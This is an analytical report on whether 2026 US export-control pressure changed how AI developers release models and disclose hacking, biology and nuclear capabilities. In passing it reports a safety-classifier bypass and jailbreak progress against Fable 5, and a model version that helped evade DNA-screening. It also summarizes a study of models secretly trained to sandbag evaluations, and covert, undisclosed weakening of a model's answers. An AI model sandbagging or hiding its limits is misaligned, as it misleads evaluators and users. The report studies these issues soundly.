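| 26 June | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with relaxed safeguards | Organizations approved by the government | Government request, for the preview as a whole |
| 21 July | Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners | Dual use and the risk of misuse |
| About 1 October | Google's Gemini 4 Argon without guardrails | Vetted defenders | Misuse by hackers |

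Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted the practice before 12 June, so fear of a repeat of the June controls cannot explain why they adopted it. According to Claw Times, OpenAI's version already had three levels in May: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to help with tasks such as testing whether an attack on a customer's own network would work. Anthropic kept the arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber follows the same pattern.

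A more general fear of government may still have contributed to developers' decisions to restrict access. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (5 May 2026) reports that sources at leading AI companies said they were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps". They were talking about government testing, not separate versions of a model, so this is only indirect evidence.

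The June episode gave developers another reason to keep the arrangement, because Anthropic recovered Mythos 5 before Fable. A developer that already knows its most sensitive customers can quickly give officials a list of them, and it can keep some revenue if officials object to the public version.

The government may want to choose those customers itself. In July the White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to help find and fix software flaws. A source told CNBC that the clearinghouse would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). That would go further than the executive order, under which the clearinghouse coordinates repairs and developers "collaborate" with officials to select partners. A White House official told CNBC that the companies still decide.

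### Google's restricted models

Google is a better test of export control's effect because it introduced its restricted models only after the June order. The first, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, is a small model that Google trained further to find and patch flaws. Google gave the US government access before announcing it, as Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Popa and Flynn say access is limited because of the technology's "dual-use nature" and do not mention export control. The term "dual-use" comes from export law, but security researchers also use it for any tool that helps both attackers and defenders.

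In September Google expanded the pilot into a larger program, Fairwind, built around a newer model. Fairwind had more than 650 partners worldwide, including governments, hospitals, energy companies and banks (Flynn 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). The announcement does not mention any government approval of those partners. At the start of October, Google released its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, to Fairwind members first, without its usual guardrails (Kovacs 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google said it was delaying public access to prevent misuse by hackers, and that it was voluntarily giving the US government early access (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were next in line, with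 no date for everyone else (Kanchwala, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). Later in October, Google also gave cyber defenders first access to another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which was topping AI rankings (Constantin 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*).

Concern about misuse explains Google's choice of customers better than fear of another Commerce order does. Commerce had cut off foreigners, so a company mainly worried about another such order would have started with American customers. Google instead sought partners worldwide and selected them by the kind of work they did. Competition probably mattered too, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already supplying the same kind of customer. The dates, however, would fit a company that became careful after Anthropic lost Fable. The executive order is the likeliest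 reason for the early government access.

Google's description of Flash Cyber also shows little sign of relabeling. Google markets the model as a tool for defenders, but the same announcement reports that the model wrote an attack on one of Google's own services that was completely reliable and got past two standard protections. A company trying to keep the model from looking like a weapon would have left out this result.

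Google's delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro was probably unrelated to the June order, though the two may look connected. Google introduced the model in May and expected to release it in June, but by mid-July it had given no new date. A spokesperson said the company was "productively engaged" with the US government, according to eWeek's *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Misses June Launch Target*. However, Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, attributes the delay to the model's need for improvement at coding and to Google's layers of management. The current and former employees who gave this account had little reason to invent an embarrassing explanation if government review was the real one.

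### Checks on customers and staff

Users' nationality was the deciding factor in the letter to Anthropic, but the checks that companies have described since then use other criteria. Google requires Fairwind members to limit access to employees on their internal security teams and to use protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password at login. These rules establish that a user works in network defense, but not what the user's nationality is.

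OpenAI wrote in June that it was working with businesses on access that would depend on how risky the customer, user or task is. The risk criteria could eventually include nationality, but OpenAI presented the plan as a way to improve safety while protecting businesses' privacy.

The government's framework covers a developer's own staff. Axios reports that during the 30-day review, a company would have to store the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. None of the reported terms refers to citizenship. These limits guard against theft by anyone, whereas deemed-export rules apply only to foreigners.

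No leading developer appears to have announced a new nationality rule for its staff since June. Developers could have adopted one without announcing it, because companies usually handle deemed exports through internal access lists and have no reason to publish them. The immediate pressure to restrict staff access also eased on 26 June, when Lutnick's second letter let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Checking the nationality of millions of customers would be expensive and would drive some of them away, so developers may have decided that another order like the one in June was too unlikely to justify the checks.

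### Developers outside the framework

Meta and xAI have had less reason to change their releases. Ramkumar's sources thought that Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, might not have to submit their models, because the framework applies only to those with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. xAI had still agreed in May to let Commerce test its powerful models, as had Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Meta attended the White House meeting on the framework on 4 August. Neither Meta nor xAI appears to have publicly blamed export control for a delay or a restriction. If their models were weaker, that would be expected, and it would be little evidence of how they would behave with a stronger one.

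Open-weight models from American companies are exempt from review, no matter how capable they are. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. A developer can therefore avoid review by publishing its model's weights, as under the AI Diffusion Rule.

Smaller developers nevertheless feared that the framework would lead customers to prefer closed models that seemed "government-approved", Fortune (2026) reports. In August, Nvidia announced an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, to argue that open development produces stronger defence. Axios also pointed to a commercial motive, since every additional model creates demand for Nvidia's chips. Neither reason depends on a fear of export control.

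Chinese developers face Beijing's export rules instead, including a catalogue of restricted technologies that already covers some recommendation algorithms. No Chinese developer appears to have publicly changed a model's release because of these rules. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Beijing may have approved the release privately, or it may not regard such models as restricted technology.

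David Sacks called Kimi K3 "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the AI race by slowing itself down with rules other countries would not follow. The release dates partly support his warning. If officials had kept GPT-5.6 in preview for a month instead of thirteen days, Kimi K3 would have come out first.

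## What is still published about dangerous capabilities?

It has been public knowledge since June 2026 that American developers release their strongest models in stages. The public has a harder time judging how dangerous those models are, because developers withhold some test results and the government keeps others secret. It matters who decided to withhold a result, because only the developers' own choices can show whether fear of export control has made them less open.

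### The halt at CAISI

On 9 June 2026, three days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out Executive Order 14409. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

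Members of both parties objected. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science office to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In the letter, reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supported the NSA's new role but argued that published findings help other researchers. He also wrote that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

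Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). CAISI had also lost two leaders since April, one after four days in the job. Khanna's main complaint was that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration, in its own AI plan, had told CAISI to study both and publish the findings "as appropriate".

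CAISI had therefore not stopped publishing altogether. The news list of NIST, its parent agency, includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. In July CAISI and its British counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3, and a report on GLM-5.3 came out after Z.ai released that model on 14 August. The later entries are two guidance documents, published after the center was renamed CAISSI. One covers incidents during AI training and testing, and the other is a draft on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI.

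None of the entries since June is an evaluation of an American model. Either the instruction never covered Chinese models or officials soon made an exception for them. The loss may be smaller than it appears, because NIST's list has few public tests of American models from the year before June.

CAISI may have an innocent reason for treating the two countries' models differently. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and repeat CAISI's tests, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic give CAISI unreleased models voluntarily and may expect it to keep the results confidential. Still, a hospital choosing an AI model can learn from CAISI that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to write cyberattacks, but cannot get a comparable CAISI report on the American models it is more likely to buy.

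The British government publishes tests of dangerous capabilities. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately planted any way in. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

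In June, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than five months later, OpenAI released a model that could do what Sol could not. The public learned of this change from London, though American officials may well have measured it too.

### Sixty pages about the framework

The government has also kept its rules for reviewing American models secret. On 7 August Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, requested the text of the White House framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It also asked who was taking part, on what terms, and under what legal authority. It sued on 1 September, arguing in *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records would lose their value within weeks. Congress faced a 30 September deadline for renewing legal protections that the government said its Gold Eagle clearinghouse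 needed, and companies were already putting new models through the review.

The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records and would release none of them, even in part. It did supply an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes.

| Withheld records | Pages | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; internal or legal advice |
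| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The 28 messages bear on the dispute over who chooses the first users of a new model. According to Bot Mutiny, they identified the trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6. This evidence supports Sam Altman's statement to his staff that officials approved customers one by one, and is hard to reconcile with the White House's position that companies decide for themselves how widely to release a model.

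The government compiled the names from customer lists that companies had given it in confidence. In this case, government secrecy also protects business information that the companies might have withheld anyway.

When Protect Democracy asked for the legal authority behind the framework and the clearinghouse, the government pointed only to the draft order. That draft, which predates the order President Trump signed on 2 June, includes a discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch. Outsiders therefore cannot check what legal authority the officials thought they were using.

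Secrecy is easier to defend for the NSA's benchmark than for the framework. Merve Hickok, who runs a research group on AI policy, accepts that publishing the benchmark could help adversaries learn which attacks the government can detect. The framework, a seven-page description of a procedure, seems less sensitive, particularly as officials have already briefed companies on it. Hickok also objected in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives Congress's auditors no role. Regulators of drugs and cars, by contrast, publish their criteria and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Hickok predicted that records requests would not get the information released either, and so far they have not. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's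 reasons for withholding it.

The secrecy affects the developers' customers too. Protect Democracy (2026) filed a sworn statement from Legion LegalTech, which had sued over the loss of Fable. Legion said that it had to choose models to build on without knowing whether officials had reviewed them, and that the government could suspend a model "under criteria I cannot read".

Secret criteria could also make developers more guarded. If officials published a rule that only a certain score on one hacking test would trigger restrictions, a developer could discuss its other results freely. A developer that does not know which results will alarm officials has a reason to be careful about all of them.

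### What developers report about hacking and biology

Anthropic and OpenAI have so far continued to disclose their main conclusions about dangerous capabilities. Since June, both have announced that their newer models are better at hacking than the models that worried officials in June.

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, just before Commerce acted. Two days later it updated the card and listed the changes at the front. One change credited an outside group's contribution to a biology test, and another revised the description of the safeguards against helping people develop competing models. Such a list makes it harder for a developer to quietly delete an awkward result after publication.

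In the card for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that they had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released. In its internal hacking tests, they equalled or outperformed Mythos 5, which Commerce had cut off in June. The card gives results from several named tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A company trying to avoid official attention would have had good reason to leave out both the claim about cyber abilities and the higher risk estimate.

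The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 contains detailed results on biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task, 13 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that someone without it would need 15 working days to reproduce the work, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the less capable Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

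Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that these results did not put the model over its next biological danger threshold, but complained that the company had not made clear what results would have. Without that information, readers can't tell from the card's figures how close the model came.

OpenAI was similarly direct about hacking. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. On 3 September, it released the model and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra met the "critical" threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Officials could cite this clear statement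 as a reason to treat the model as a weapon.

OpenAI has since added new tests. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has three groups of capability tests for biology and chemistry, two for hacking and two for AI that improves AI. The biology tests take up 16 pages, and Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes some he had not seen before. In one, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have learned the answers from published papers. In another test, an outside company measured how much of a simulated laboratory's work the model could do alone, with three harmless organisms standing in for dangerous ones.

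Outside testers also publish findings. SecureBio, a group that works on biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release and tested versions with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports no sudden jump in the model's biological abilities but identifies a weakness in its safeguards. An early version without the separate classifiers rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders of genetic material. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout.

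These reports are evidence that developers did not generally stop disclosing dangerous capabilities after June, but they do not show that developers have stopped worrying about export control. Developers may have had other reasons to publish. American officials were testing the strongest models before release, so hiding an ability from the public would probably not have hidden it from them. California's SB 53 also requires some disclosures about new models. And announcing that a model has reached a "critical" level of ability can impress customers as well as alarm officials.

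Researchers could make a more exact comparison by sorting every cyber, biological and nuclear test in the cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, and for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, into three groups: results with numbers, results only in words, and results withheld for a stated reason. But four cards from two developers would be a very small sample. Developers also replace tests that every new model passes with harder ones. If a card had 20 scored tests in the spring and its successor had 15, the developer might have become more secretive or might have dropped five tests that had become too easy. The count would also leave out any test that a developer ran but didn't disclose.

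### Why nuclear results stay secret

Tests of AI models' nuclear weapons knowledge would be the least informative part of such a count, because the law made their results hard to publish long before anyone proposed export controls on AI models. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design or manufacture of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies as soon as someone works it out, even if they never saw a government document.

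In 1979 a federal judge used this law to stop *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The author had pieced the article together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the law could restrict private work like this. An AI developer faces the same uncertainty, because a model that combined public facts into a workable weapon design might produce Restricted Data during a test.

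Checking a model's answers is also much harder for nuclear weapons than for biology. Biologists can write a difficult exam from published research and have other scientists check the answers. For many questions about nuclear weapons, only people with security clearances know the right answer, and if they publicly marked a model's answer as correct, they would confirm a secret.

Since 2024, Anthropic has relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons, to test its models. Anthropic wrote in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it does not publish the results, and that the NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. The company therefore could not publish the details.

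Anthropic and the NNSA have been able to publish some information about safeguards. In August 2025 they announced a classifier that identifies worrying conversations about nuclear technology with 96 percent accuracy in early tests. That figure measures how well the classifier separates a physics student's question from a suspicious one, not how much the model knows about nuclear weapons.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has no nuclear heading among its capability tests because in April 2025, more than a year before the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI removed nuclear risks from the categories it routinely tracks. A missing nuclear score is therefore poor evidence that a developer is hiding an ability from export-control officials.

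### A discovery that nobody will describe

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found dangerous weaknesses in cryptography but kept most of the details secret.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the news came out in pieces. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, which may one day break much of today's encryption. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. On Wednesday, the NSA called for the move to these newer, "post-quantum" standards to speed up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight large technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

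The announcements concerned two discoveries, though many people thought there was only one. Anthropic had already published the first, which suggests that the mathematics behind two post-quantum algorithms is somewhat weaker than experts had thought. The second, which is secret, affects encryption in use now. By the end of the week, the price of Bitcoin had plunged and people online were speculating that banks would be exposed within days.

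Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the second discovery in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently found flaws in part of the internet's cryptography. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the algorithms. They do not affect the American post-quantum standards, and the companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Both companies said they would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

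The companies did not name the affected algorithms, describe their own methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government explained whether the findings weaken the mathematical assumptions behind the affected standards or break them completely. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which is widely used in online finance.

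Keeping the methods secret does the public little harm, because an ordinary user cannot repair an algorithm and an attacker could exploit the details. Without the algorithms' names, a company that uses several kinds of encryption cannot decide which to replace first, although moving entirely to the new standards would solve the problem. Without the dates, outsiders cannot judge whether the companies and the government warned the public as soon as they reasonably could.

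It is unclear how much of this secrecy the companies chose. They wrote that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not say whether officials had stopped them from publishing anything. The White House promoted the statement on social media. A US official told Caputo and colleagues that terrible outcomes were less likely while companies and the government worked together like this.

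The NSA and the companies apparently had some disagreement in private. In early December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their 5 December statement. They wrote that laboratories outside the United States were also doing such research, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. However, they agreed to restrict access to the findings and to add safeguards that keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

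In this case, Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about an alarming ability that officials might otherwise have learned of much later, which does not fit the idea that fear of export control makes developers hide what their models can do. But the joint statement shows that the public may learn little even when developers are open with officials. Nobody has reported that the government used an export licence or any other legal order to keep the details secret. If it only made a request, the secrecy may be as hard to challenge in court as the informal review of new models.

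The Dutch government took a more formal approach in 2012. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and wanted to publish the work in the American journal *Science*. The government told him that sending the paper abroad was an export of dual-use technology under European law and needed a licence. He applied under protest, the government granted the licence in April, and *Science* published the paper in June. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court. A district court upheld it in 2013 and rejected the argument that the work was exempt as basic research. In 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, without settling whether publishing such a paper requires a licence. As far as anyone knows, the licence demand restricted Fouchier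 more than the consultation restricted Anthropic and OpenAI. But it led to a decision he could contest, and other scientists could read the whole paper within a few months.

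## Is there evidence that developers understate what their models can do?

Soon after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, commentators predicted that other developers would report less. Rational Standard's *The Cobra Effect Comes for AI* argued that the order signalled to the industry that "transparency is a liability". R Street, a free-market think tank, warned that rules that appear arbitrary invite gaming and selective compliance. Others expected developers to test less, because nobody can punish a company for a result it never obtained. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that security experts worried developers would remove their models' ability to find software flaws, which defenders already relied on.

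These predictions assume that the government punished Anthropic for being open, which is only partly true. Amazon reported the bypass, and an official told Lawrence that Anthropic's reaction to the concerns had led to the controls. A competitor could conclude from this that it should fix problems faster. But Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos had also drawn officials' attention, so a competitor could just as easily decide to give fewer warnings.

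Anthropic has not removed its models' ability to find flaws. Luta Security, Katie Moussouris's company, argued that no developer could do so without making its model worse at fixing bugs and checking repairs. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safety classifier in June, but wrote in September that Fable 5.1 would let every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The predictions about testing and reporting are harder to check, because outsiders can't tell why a result is missing.

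### What would count as understatement

A developer understates a model's abilities when its public account leads a careful reader to expect less than the developer's own results show or a competent test would find. A developer can do this without intending to mislead.

| Form | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak effort | Testers give the model one attempt and few tools | Outsiders get much higher scores from the same model |
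| Omitted tests | The developer drops a test that the last model nearly passed | Successive system cards, internal logs |
| Moved thresholds | The developer redefines "critical" after seeing the results | Dated versions of its safety policy |
| Mild wording | The summary calls a large gain "modest" | The scores in the body of the card |

Testing a model with little effort can make it look much less capable than it is. Suppose a model breaks into a test network on 10 percent of its attempts. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A developer could accurately report either figure, but the higher one better reflects the risk from an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

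Thresholds are easier to check, at least for OpenAI. Its safety policy of April 2025 already defined "critical" cyber ability partly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra in nearly the same terms when it announced that the model had reached that level, so it evidently had not raised the threshold to avoid the label. OpenAI also keeps a dated log of changes to Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026). On 22 September, for example, it noted that it had updated some alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions.

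### Gaps before June 2026

Developers' reports had serious gaps before anyone put an AI model under export control. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found in its July 2025 *AI Safety Index* that only three of seven leading companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that monitored AI companies, examined those three developers' reports in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He mainly criticized the companies for seldom explaining why their results, which often looked strong, meant a model was safe. He also thought they were failing to bring out their models' best performance and published too little for outsiders to tell how far short they fell.

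Developers have published some model reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither company had reason to fear the Commerce Department then, though a similar omission today might look like a sign of such fear.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to new indicators and the addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI to the index. The developers were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models, none of which is a dangerous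 capability. The index measures whether a company discloses information but doesn't test whether that information is accurate.

All these studies predate the June order, so they provide a baseline but cannot show its effect. If a later index finds lower scores, the order may not be the cause, because scores were already falling while the US government was relaxing its rules on AI.

### When outsiders ran their own tests

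The best-known disagreement between a developer and an outside tester involved the developer overstating what its model could do. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, tested the released model the following April and measured about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different subset of the problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had announced.

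By contrast, XBOW, which sells automated security testing, found GPT-5 more capable at hacking than OpenAI's tests had indicated. Those tests had shown only a modest improvement over GPT-5's predecessors, but in August 2025 XBOW reported that its system's performance more than doubled when it used the new model. XBOW had a commercial reason to advertise the improvement, but the result is plausible because it had built tools to help a model with this work. Weak effort in OpenAI's testing explains the difference better than concealment does, since OpenAI was promoting GPT-5 as its best model and had no reason to fear a licence requirement.

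GPT-5.6 Sol is a more relevant case, because OpenAI released it just after Commerce acted against Anthropic. OpenAI rated the model's cyber abilities "high", one level below "critical". But a source told CNN that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). A skeptic could argue that OpenAI chose the lower rating to calm officials.

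The UK AI Security Institute's results support OpenAI's rating of Sol. On the institute's simulated company network, Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "critical", nearly always succeeded. One network is a narrow test, and it does not show how Sol compares with Mythos. But if OpenAI had rated Sol too low, Sol would more likely have managed some of what Astra did. OpenAI also seems to have told officials roughly what it believed about Sol, so it probably hid little from the government.

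Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 posed a low risk of greatly speeding up AI research, and wrote that findings from METR, a research group that tests AI models, were consistent with this. This supports Anthropic's assessment, although Anthropic chose how to summarize METR's findings. CAISI could check many more of the developers' claims, but it has published no evaluation of an American model since June.

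Outside testers might also miss deliberate deception. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues, some of them at the UK institute, had one team prepare five models and secretly train some of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team could not reliably identify those models. When the researchers briefly trained the models on a correct answer, the weakened ones recovered their full performance. However, this sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform. Testers would need the developer's permission to train a commercial model this way.

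### Fewer independent checks

British testers have had less access to new models since June. Anthropic worked with the UK AI Security Institute before releasing Fable 5, but in September it released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. At first, only a set of US organizations received the model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models.

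Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British until American officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

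If the official was right, the same policy may explain why Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1. The policy did not end British testing altogether, since the institute tested GPT-6 Astra around its release and later published results. But if the institute tests a model only after launch, customers have to rely on the developer's account at first, and an understatement would take longer to discover.

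### Anthropic's two claims in June

Anthropic made two claims in June that seem to conflict. It wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. It also wrote that the bypass of Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, had exposed no capability that weaker models lacked.

Anthropic reconciled the two claims by distinguishing the model from its safeguarded version, Fable. In its view, Fable offered users "no such unique offensive capabilities" because the safeguards blocked them. The claims are consistent, but the one about Fable holds only if the safeguards work, and a bypass is evidence about how well they do. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, pointed out that Anthropic considered the unsafeguarded model too great a cyber risk for public release. Fable might therefore also pose a national security risk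 if people could easily jailbreak it.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covered only what Amazon's researchers obtained, so it does not show what an attacker would gain on harder code. A classifier that lets through a request to fix a simple flaw may also let through the same request about a flaw that only Mythos could find. Anthropic could answer that most serious attacks involve further steps, such as combining several exploits, and that its classifiers would block those steps.

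Nobody has published a direct experiment that could settle the question. Researchers would choose real software with a flaw that Mythos 5 could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 missed. They would then use Amazon's technique on Fable and see whether Fable got further than the two weaker models.

Anthropic chose mild wording about its safeguards. Its 12 June statement named the UK institute among its testers and said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Its system card had recorded that the institute achieved a substantial bypass and believed it was making progress toward a universal one. Anthropic had not hidden this, since the card was public, and the statement warned that universal jailbreaks would probably appear eventually. But a customer who read only the statement would have thought the safeguards somewhat stronger than the card suggested.

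Anthropic did not play down Mythos 5 itself. It repeated its strongest claim about the model on 30 June, the day Commerce withdrew the controls, when a company afraid of further controls would have kept quiet about hacking. Critics were more likely to accuse it of exaggerating. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported one expert's view that its warnings were "pure hype".

### Limits that users could not see

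Anthropic at first hid from users that Fable 5's help with AI development was limited. The limits applied to tasks such as designing specialized chips or the systems that train a model across many machines.

According to the system card, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it worked (with "steering vectors"), or retraining a small number of its weights. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Fortune (2026) reported that critics thought a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't.

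Anthropic reversed the policy within days and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff", according to Willison. Once the limits were visible, software developers who used Fable in their products would receive a reason for each refusal.

Export control is a poor explanation for these limits. The card appeared three days before Commerce's letter, and the limits did not cover hacking, the capability that worried officials. Anthropic said it did not want to help the developers most willing to break its terms of service, and critics suspected it wanted to hold back competitors. Either motive could lead a company to hide a capability without any threat from the government.

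The limits could also have misled outside testers. A researcher who tested the public version of Fable on AI development would have recorded a low score, with no sign that Anthropic had lowered it. Anthropic disclosed the limits in general terms on the card, so a careful researcher could have suspected the problem but could not have found out which answers it affected.

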